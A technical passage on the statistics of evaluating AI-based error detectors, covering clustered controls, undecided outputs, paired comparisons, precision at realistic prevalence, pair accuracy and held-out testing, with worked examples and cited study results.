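The correlation ρ is hard to estimate. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that pilot studies are usually too small to measure it well, and that common corrections for clustering understate the uncertainty when there are few clusters. A tester with few sources can report the interval for two or three plausible values of ρ.

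The estimate of the design effect should also come from the controls alone. In a mixed sample, a good detector's different verdicts on sound and defective items would look like correlation within each item. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) computes the design effect separately for correct and incorrect answers.

If the detector flags no controls, the tester can't estimate ρ, because all the results are the same. Assuming ρ = 0.5 raises the two-sided bound for 0 of 120 from 3.0% to about 7.4%. The second figure is approximate because it comes from putting an effective number into a binomial formula. A safer method is to count each source as one item. No flags on any of 30 sources then gives a bound of 11.6%, whatever the correlation among the variants.

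### A result that clustering removed

*We Fixed the Scorer First* shows how repeated runs can make chance differences look like findings. The study compared four setups for AI code review on 8 code files, each with a planted defect. Each setup reviewed every file three times, for a total of 24 runs per setup. A setup with two review passes found the defect in 22 runs, and one with a single pass found it in 14.

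Fisher's exact test, which treats the 24 runs as independent, gave p = 0.017 for this comparison. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two setups were equally good, and researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05. Another comparison, of 18 runs against 9, gave p = 0.019.

But runs on the same file mostly had the same result. In 21 of the 32 combinations of file and setup, the AI found the defect all three times or never. The author therefore repeated the analysis with the file as the unit:

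1. For each file, subtract the number of finds with one pass from the number with two. The results were 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 for five files and 0 for the other three, a total of 8.
2. If the setups are equally good, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Eight files give 2⁸ = 256 combinations of signs.
3. Count the combinations whose total is at least as far from zero as the real one. Only those in which all five differences point the same way qualify, and they make up 2 in 32.

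The p-value rose from 0.017 to 0.0625, and for the comparison of 18 with 9 it rose from 0.019 to 0.109, so neither result was still significant. Correcting only for the author's four comparisons would also have made both nonsignificant, with a smallest p-value of 0.068.

More runs on the same 8 files would have added little. For a count of wins and losses to give a p-value below 0.05, at least six files must differ, all in the same direction. The author estimates that a new study would need 12 to 25 files for an 80% chance of detecting a moderate advantage. The existing data show only that this design could not detect an effect from a second pass, not that there is none.

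The runs also varied a lot for reasons unrelated to the second round. Two setups used identical prompts in their first round, yet one found the defect in 15 of 24 runs and the other in 20. The second round added only 3 finds for the first setup and 2 for the other.

These figures concern recall, but testers can easily make the same error with near-miss controls. If a detector flags three variants of one Halden Tools sentence, the tester may have found only one weakness.

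### Undecided results

A detector sometimes gives no usable verdict because it declines to answer, times out, crashes or returns text in the wrong format. Each of these outcomes belongs in a separate column, and the item stays in the denominator.

*VerifierBench* counts passes (P), failures (F) and cases without a valid decision (U) for every group of items, and the three must add up to the number of items (N). The table shows why this matters for valid solutions, where a failure is what this report calls a false positive.

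| Model that wrote the checking programs | Passed | Wrongly flagged | Undecided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 1,012 | 545 | 9 | 1,566 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 997 | 325 | 244 | 1,566 |

DeepSeek's programs accepted slightly fewer valid solutions than GPT-6-astra's, failing to accept 36.3% compared with 35.4%. They look much better if only wrongly flagged solutions are reported (20.8% compared with 34.8%), because that count leaves out the 244 valid solutions on which DeepSeek's programs gave no decision.

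If a tester dropped the undecided cases, the denominators would differ because each model would be judged only on the cases it decided. A detector that crashed on every difficult control could reach a false-positive rate of 0%. With all three counts, readers can calculate the rate that fits their use. A developer who sends undecided items to a human reviewer may want to count them with the flagged items, since both take the reviewer's time.

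A similar choice arose in the code-review study, where an outside tool returned nothing in 7 of its 24 runs and found the defect in 9. Its recall was 9 of 24 (38%) with the empty runs included, or 9 of 17 (53%) without them. The study reports the first as its main figure and also gives the second.

Even a separate column for technical failures misses some of them. If a program catches its own internal error and then returns "fail", *VerifierBench* treats the result as a valid decision and counts it as a rejection. A tester who wants to know why a detector flagged sound items therefore also has to read its error logs.

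### Comparing two detectors on the same items

When a tester runs two detectors on the same controls, the tester should compare the results item by item. McNemar's test uses only the items on which the detectors disagree, because items that both flag or both pass don't help to distinguish them. In this invented example, a tester runs detectors A and B on 100 controls from 100 sources.

| | B flags | B passes |
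|---|---|---|
| A flags | 6 | 12 |
| A passes | 3 | 79 |

A flags 18 controls and B flags 9. They disagree on 15, and A raises the false alarm on 12 of those. If the detectors were equally likely to be wrong on these items, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3, in either direction, would be 0.035. A test that treated the two results as coming from separate sets of 100 items would give about 0.10, because it would not account for both detectors being run on the same easy and hard items.

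The tester should run the same comparison on the matched positives, because B may raise fewer false alarms simply by flagging less of everything. The tester also needs to decide in advance how to count undecided results, for example as flags for both detectors.

Clustering affects paired tests too. In the code-review study, a second round raised one setup's finds from 15 to 18 of 24 runs, with three gains and no losses. McNemar's test gives p = 0.25, which is too low because the test treats the three gains as independent, and all three came from the same file. When each source has several variants, the tester can sum the differences within each source and run a sign-flip test on the sums, as the study did for its files.

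*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows how much correcting for clustering can change the number of questions needed. It compared neighbouring models in a ranking on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For one pair, most of the difference came from a few subjects, so after the correction the number of questions needed to tell the models apart rose from 432 to 13,621, more than the test contains. The test was too small to separate four of nine such pairs before the correction and six after it.

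### A model table

The table below uses invented numbers to report three control families for checkers of reports like the one on Halden Tools. The headcount family has four variants from each of 30 companies' reports, so its interval uses the adjustment for clustering, with ρ = 0.5. In the other two families, each control comes from a different company's report. The hedged causes have a Wilson interval, and the rounded totals have a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval.

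| | Headcounts for different dates | Hedged causes | Rounded totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Contradiction checker | Overclaim checker | Arithmetic checker |
| Items | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Independent sources | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Flagged | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Undecided | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| False-positive rate | 10.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| 95% interval | 4.1% to 22.3% | 8.1% to 26.1% | 0% to 6.0% |
| Matched positives caught | 102 of 120 | 45 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
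| Threshold for a flag | Score of 0.50 or more | Score of 0.60 or more | Gap above £0.15 million |
| Detector version | 2.1 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Seen during tuning? | No | No | Yes |

The table should include the threshold and version because changing either creates a different detector with different rates. If the detector uses a language model, the version should cover the prompt, the exact model and the surrounding code.

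The arithmetic checker has the best figures, but its developers had already used these 60 items to find and fix two bugs. Its interval therefore doesn't put a reliable bound on the false-positive rate for new rounded totals. To measure that rate, the tester would have to run version 3.0 on controls the developers haven't seen.

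## What does a result on near-miss controls say about precision in use?

Precision in use, the share of a detector's flags that are correct, depends on more than the false-positive rate on near-miss controls. To estimate it, a developer also needs to know the detector's recall, how common the defect is, how common each kind of sound output is, and how often the detector flags each kind.

### The weighted formula

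Write π for prevalence and r for recall. The overall false-positive rate is the same weighted sum as before, with a share wₖ and a rate fₖ for each kind of sound output. Correct flags make up πr of all checked items, so

Precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ)].

In the invented example below, a detector checks 10,000 claims. Of these, 2% are defective, and 10% of the sound claims resemble defects.

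| Kind of claim | Claims | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 200 | 90% | 180 |
| Sound, resembles a defect | 980 | 20% | 196 |
| Sound, no resemblance | 8,820 | 0.5% | 44 |
| All | 10,000 | 4.2% | 420 |

Precision is 180 / 420, or 43%. A tester with only easy controls would apply the 0.5% rate to all 9,800 sound claims, expect 49 false alarms and predict a precision of 79%. Applying the near-miss rate to every sound claim is just as misleading, because it gives 1,960 false alarms and a precision of 8%.

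The formula also shows that precision would improve most from reducing false alarms on near misses, which are a tenth of the sound claims but cause 82% of the false alarms. Halving the false-positive rate on near misses would raise precision to 56%, while eliminating all false alarms on the other sound claims would raise it only to 48%.

### Why precision is lower in use than in a balanced test

Half of the items in a balanced test set are defective. If a detector flags 180 of 200 matched positives and 40 of 200 near-miss controls, 82% of its flags are correct. With 200 easy controls instead, it flags about one control, and 99% of its flags are correct. In use, 43% of its flags will be correct, because the output users check contains 49 sound claims for every defective one.

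The formula is easier to read as odds. If f is the weighted false-positive rate, then

Correct flags / false flags = π / (1 − π) × r / f.

In the example, f is 2.45%, so the odds that a flag is correct are 1/49 × 36.7, or about three correct flags for every four false ones. In a balanced set the first factor is 1, so precision measured there doesn't reflect how rare true cases are in use.

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, calculated this effect for tools that look for invented or wrong citations. About 54% of the 1,119 entries in their main test set were defective. The table adds the precision on that set, calculated from the published recall and false-positive rates.

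| Tool | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision in the test set | Precision at 5% prevalence | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 92% | 33.4% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 87% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Lookup of the paper's DOI | 21.8% | 4.3% | 86% | 21.1% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 71% | 9.7% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 61% | 6.4% | 2.6% |

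The DOI lookup, which only checks a paper's digital identifier, has the lowest false-positive rate but not the highest precision, because it finds so few defects.

In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) measured such a drop directly. Their detector searches stock-market prices for sudden moves that mark economic announcements, and official calendars show which detections are real.

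| Times searched | Share with a real announcement | Detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 100% | 126 | 100% |
| First Friday of each month | 82% | 122 | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month | 10.5% | 596 | 18% |

Averaging the first two precisions would predict 95.5% for the third setting. The precision formula gave 17.7%, using the recall in that setting and a false-positive rate of 36.1% derived from the detector's rule. That high rate came from a scaling mistake in the code. The Federal Reserve meetings couldn't reveal the mistake because that set had no negatives, so it couldn't produce false positives.

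### Does the false-positive rate carry over?

*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out that recall and the false-positive rate, unlike precision, don't depend on prevalence. But these two rates carry over to a new setting only if the items within each class stay similar. *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* (2019) states this assumption formally, requiring the features of the negatives to have the same distribution in both settings.

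The assumption can fail badly. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a citation-checking program, the model wrongly flagged 47.0% of valid machine-learning references but only 4.5% of valid references in a second collection, made up of journal articles that databases record cleanly. The program returned fewer ambiguous partial matches for those articles. GPT-5.1 declined to judge 22 of the 341 entries in the second collection, but even if all 22 were valid and counted as flags, the rate would be only about 17%.

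A change in the mix of sound claims can also reverse a ranking. Suppose detector A flags 20% of near misses and 0.5% of other sound claims, detector B flags 10% and 2%, and both have the same recall. If near misses make up 10% of sound claims, A flags fewer sound claims overall (2.45% against 2.8%) and so has higher precision. If they make up 20%, B flags fewer (3.6% against 4.4%) and has higher precision. Kim and colleagues are right that changing prevalence alone does not change the order of the detectors, but only if the mix of sound claims stays fixed.

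### Two detectors on real peer reviews

*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 1,161 real reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. A hallucination here is a claim in a review that the submitted paper contradicts or doesn't support. Two experts read the reviews without seeing any detector's output and found 20 hallucinations, a prevalence of 1.7%.

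| Detector | Hallucinations caught (of 20) | Other reviews flagged (of 1,141) | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 3 | 0.3% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 | 22.1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, not fine-tuned | 19 | 337 | 29.5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 | 376 | 33.0% | 5% |

Qwen3-32B was fine-tuned on reviews into which a language model had inserted hallucinations. On a balanced test set of such reviews, its precision was 87% and its recall 85%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 13%. At a prevalence of 1.7%, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 10%, so the lower prevalence alone accounts for most of the fall in precision from 87% to 7%.

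The rest came from the higher false-positive rate on real reviews. One possible reason is that Lin and colleagues built the artificial set from reviews that agreed with the conference's summary of the reviews, which may have left out the more confusing ones. They also found a natural near miss, in which some reviewers quote an exaggerated claim from the paper and the detector treats it as the reviewer's own error.

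With only 20 hallucinations, the comparison is imprecise. Catching all 20 is compatible with a true recall as low as 83%. Of Claude's 20 flags, 17 were correct, which is compatible with a true precision anywhere from 62% to 97%.

### When is low precision acceptable?

The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B could still be useful for screening. It cut the number of reviews someone has to check from 1,161 to 272 without missing any known hallucination. About one in 14 flagged reviews contained a hallucination, compared with one in 58 overall.

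Choosing Qwen over Claude means reading 252 more reviews to find three more hallucinations, or 84 for each. That is worthwhile if missing a hallucination is worse than doing 84 extra readings and the staff have time for them, but not if reviewers will stop taking the flags seriously after a few dozen false alarms. Kim and colleagues give similar advice for checking citations. They favor a low false-positive rate when reviewers' time is the limit, and recall when misses are serious or defects are common.

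Lin and colleagues suggest that a person or a stronger model could make the final decision on the 272 reviews. If Claude made that decision and gave the same verdicts as before, the combined system would catch only 17 of the 20 hallucinations, because Claude would miss the same three again. The first stage would then save some computation but would not improve on Claude's recall. To catch all 20, the second stage would have to recognize the three that Claude missed.

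### Estimating the weights

A tester can estimate both the weights and the prevalence from a random sample of real output:

1. Draw the sample from everything the detector will check, not just from its flags.
2. Have people label each item as defective or sound without seeing the detector's verdict.
3. Sort the sound items into control families by a written rule, such as "gives two different headcounts for one company".
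4. Divide the number in each family by the number of sound items.

Suppose a sample of 1,000 claims contains 20 defective ones, and 98 of the 980 sound ones are near misses. The estimated prevalence of defects is then 2% and the near-miss weight is 10%, as in the worked example. The prevalence estimate is the less certain of the two, because 20 defects in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 1.2% to 3.1%. With the other inputs held fixed, precision ranges from 31% to 54% over that interval.

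The tester should also run the detector on the 98 real near misses. If it flags about 20 of them, the 20% rate from the constructed controls is realistic. If it flags only 5, the controls were harder than real output and the tester should use the lower rate. A family of near misses that people rarely write can still matter if the AI system writes it often. For example, the precision of the currency check in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* would depend heavily on how often the model writes faithful amounts in currency format.

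The weights can change after the test. For the citation tools, real papers published after a model's training data ends are a kind of near miss, because they are as unfamiliar to the model as invented ones. GPT-5.1's false-positive rate was 41.1% on the main test set and 75.9% on papers from 2024 and 2025. Such papers make up a larger share of new bibliographies every year, so an old estimate of the weights will make precision look too high.

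A developer whose detector is already running can measure precision directly by checking a random sample of its flags. Lin and colleagues similarly checked 200 consecutive flags from a larger collection of reviews and confirmed 11, or 5.5%. Checking flags is simpler than estimating every term in the formula, but it can't be done until the detector is in use, and it doesn't show what the detector missed.

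Developers sometimes work backwards and estimate prevalence from the share of items flagged. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting such raw shares with error rates measured on items that people have labeled. With s for the share flagged, the correction is

π = (s − f) / (r − f).

In the worked example, s is 4.2% and f is 2.45%, which gives the correct prevalence of 2%. A tester who used the easy rate of 0.5% for f would get 4.1%, because the formula would count many of the near-miss false alarms as defects.

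### Giving a range

If the weights are unknown, the tester can report precision for several plausible values. The table uses the detector from the worked example.

| Prevalence | 5% of sound claims are near misses | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38% | 27% | 17% |
| 2% | 55% | 43% | 29% |
| 5% | 76% | 66% | 52% |

A break-even point can be more useful than a wide range. At 2% prevalence, more than half of this detector's flags are correct if near misses make up less than about 7% of sound claims. A developer may be able to judge whether the share is below that level without estimating it exactly.

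Prevalence must be measured in the same unit the detector checks. Kim and colleagues treat 2% as realistic for citations at a conference, but they cite an audit that found invented citations in 53 of 4,841 accepted papers. That is 1.1% of papers, and the share of citations that are invented is probably much smaller, since a paper with one invented citation usually has many real ones. Unless the audit missed most cases, 2% is too high for that conference. At 0.5%, the lowest prevalence they tried, Claude Opus 4.7's precision falls to 2.9%.

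### Matched positives at the same threshold

A detector that never flags anything passes every near-miss control, so a low false-positive rate means little without recall. Flagging everything can also produce a respectable F1 score. *AEGIS* (2026), a study of tools that find security flaws in code, notes that doing so on a balanced set gives 100% recall, 50% precision and an F1 score of 0.67, although the false-positive rate is 100%.

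Both rates must also come from the same threshold, the score above which the detector raises a flag. The table gives figures for an invented detector at three thresholds, with 2% prevalence and 10% near misses.

| Threshold | Near-miss controls flagged | Easy controls flagged | Matched positives caught | Precision in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40% | 2.0% | 97% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.5% | 90% | 43% |
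| 0.7 | 5% | 0.1% | 60% | 67% |

Combining the 97% recall from the first row with the false-positive rates from the last row would give a precision of 77%, which this detector doesn't reach at any of the three thresholds.

The best threshold for a balanced test is often too low for real use, where false alarms have many more chances to occur. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found that decision rules tuned on development data did not carry over when prevalence changed. The tester should therefore choose the threshold based on the expected prevalence and the harm from each type of error, then report both rates at that threshold.

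### Pair accuracy

Pair accuracy is the share of matched pairs in which the detector flags the positive but not the control. It is Gardner and colleagues' contrast consistency applied to pairs. *CARETS* (2022), a test of models that answer questions about images, calls the same measure "comprehensive accuracy". As *MetaVul* (2026) points out, a detector that flags both members of every pair gets 50% ordinary accuracy but zero pair accuracy.

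Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, paired code that had a security flaw with its repaired version. The table gives some of their results on 1,000 pairs.

| Model | Both right (pair accuracy) | Both flagged | Both passed | Both wrong | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.672 |
| grok-4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 0.667 |
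| opus-4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 0.628 |
| qwen3-8b | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 0.590 |
| qwen3-coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 0.524 |

gpt-5.2 has the highest F1 score because it flags almost everything. Its pair accuracy is close to that of qwen3-coder, which has the lowest F1 score. Some labels come from unverified code changes, so the models may be somewhat better than these figures suggest. But label errors can't explain why F1 and pair accuracy rank the models so differently.

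Pair accuracy gives some credit for random flagging. A detector that flags each item at random with probability p gets both items right in p(1 − p) of the pairs, which is 25% when p is one half, and both wrong in just as many. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the share of pairs with both items wrong from the share with both right. This net score is 15.8 points for opus-4.8 and 9.5 for qwen3-8b, although qwen3-8b has the higher pair accuracy.

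The net score is recall minus the false-positive rate on the controls, so it adds no information once those two rates are reported. Pair accuracy does add information, because it depends on whether the correct answers fall on the same pairs. With 90% recall and a 20% false-positive rate on 100 pairs, a detector could get both items right in 70 to 80 pairs. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) derives the range when only the total number of correct answers is known. For the same 170 correct answers out of 200, that range is 70 to 85 pairs.

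Pair accuracy can't replace recall and the false-positive rate in the precision formula. It can also give a detector credit for raising a flag for the wrong reason, such as flagging the contradictory headcounts in response to the company's name. To guard against this, *MetaVul* adds a score that requires the detector to identify the right type of flaw and at least one correct line of code. A tester of contradiction checkers could similarly require the detector to point to the two conflicting statements.

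### When the controls stop measuring anything

A detector tuned on its controls may pass them without getting better at similar items in real output. Suppose developers bring the false-positive rate on near-miss controls down from 20% to 0%, but the detector still flags 15% of near misses in real output. In the worked example, the formula would then give a precision of 80%, while users would see 49%.

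This can happen even if nobody trains the detector on the controls. Kim and colleagues tried four wordings of a prompt on 150 citations and found that the wording alone changed a model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Some of these differences are real, but a developer who tries many prompts and keeps the best score will partly be selecting for chance. If 20 prompts all have a true false-positive rate of 10% and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags no more than 2 of 60 controls (3.3%) is about two in three.

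The remedy is a new held-out set that the developers use only after they have finalized the prompt, threshold and code. If they change the detector in response to the result, that set becomes development data and they need another one for their next claim. The new set should also use new source material. In *HALLMARK*, 109 of the 244 defective entries in the hidden test set are altered versions of papers that appear as valid entries in the public data, so a developer could have seen the originals.

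A higher false-positive rate on the fresh set doesn't prove overfitting, because the new controls may be harder. Kim and colleagues developed their own citation checker alongside the benchmark and left it out of the ranking for that reason. Its false-positive rate rose from 5.1% on the development set to 8.0% on the held-out set. That 2.9-point rise is unremarkable, because the changes for the language models they had not tuned ranged from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 8.2, excluding one model with many failed calls. Testers can make the same comparison by running an untuned detector on both sets.

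Even a clean held-out result can go out of date if the detector relies on a model that another company hosts. Kim and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 7.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. They attribute such changes to drift in the hosted service. At the same recall and prevalence, that change would roughly halve the odds that a flag is correct. Developers therefore need to repeat the test periodically, even if they have changed nothing themselves.
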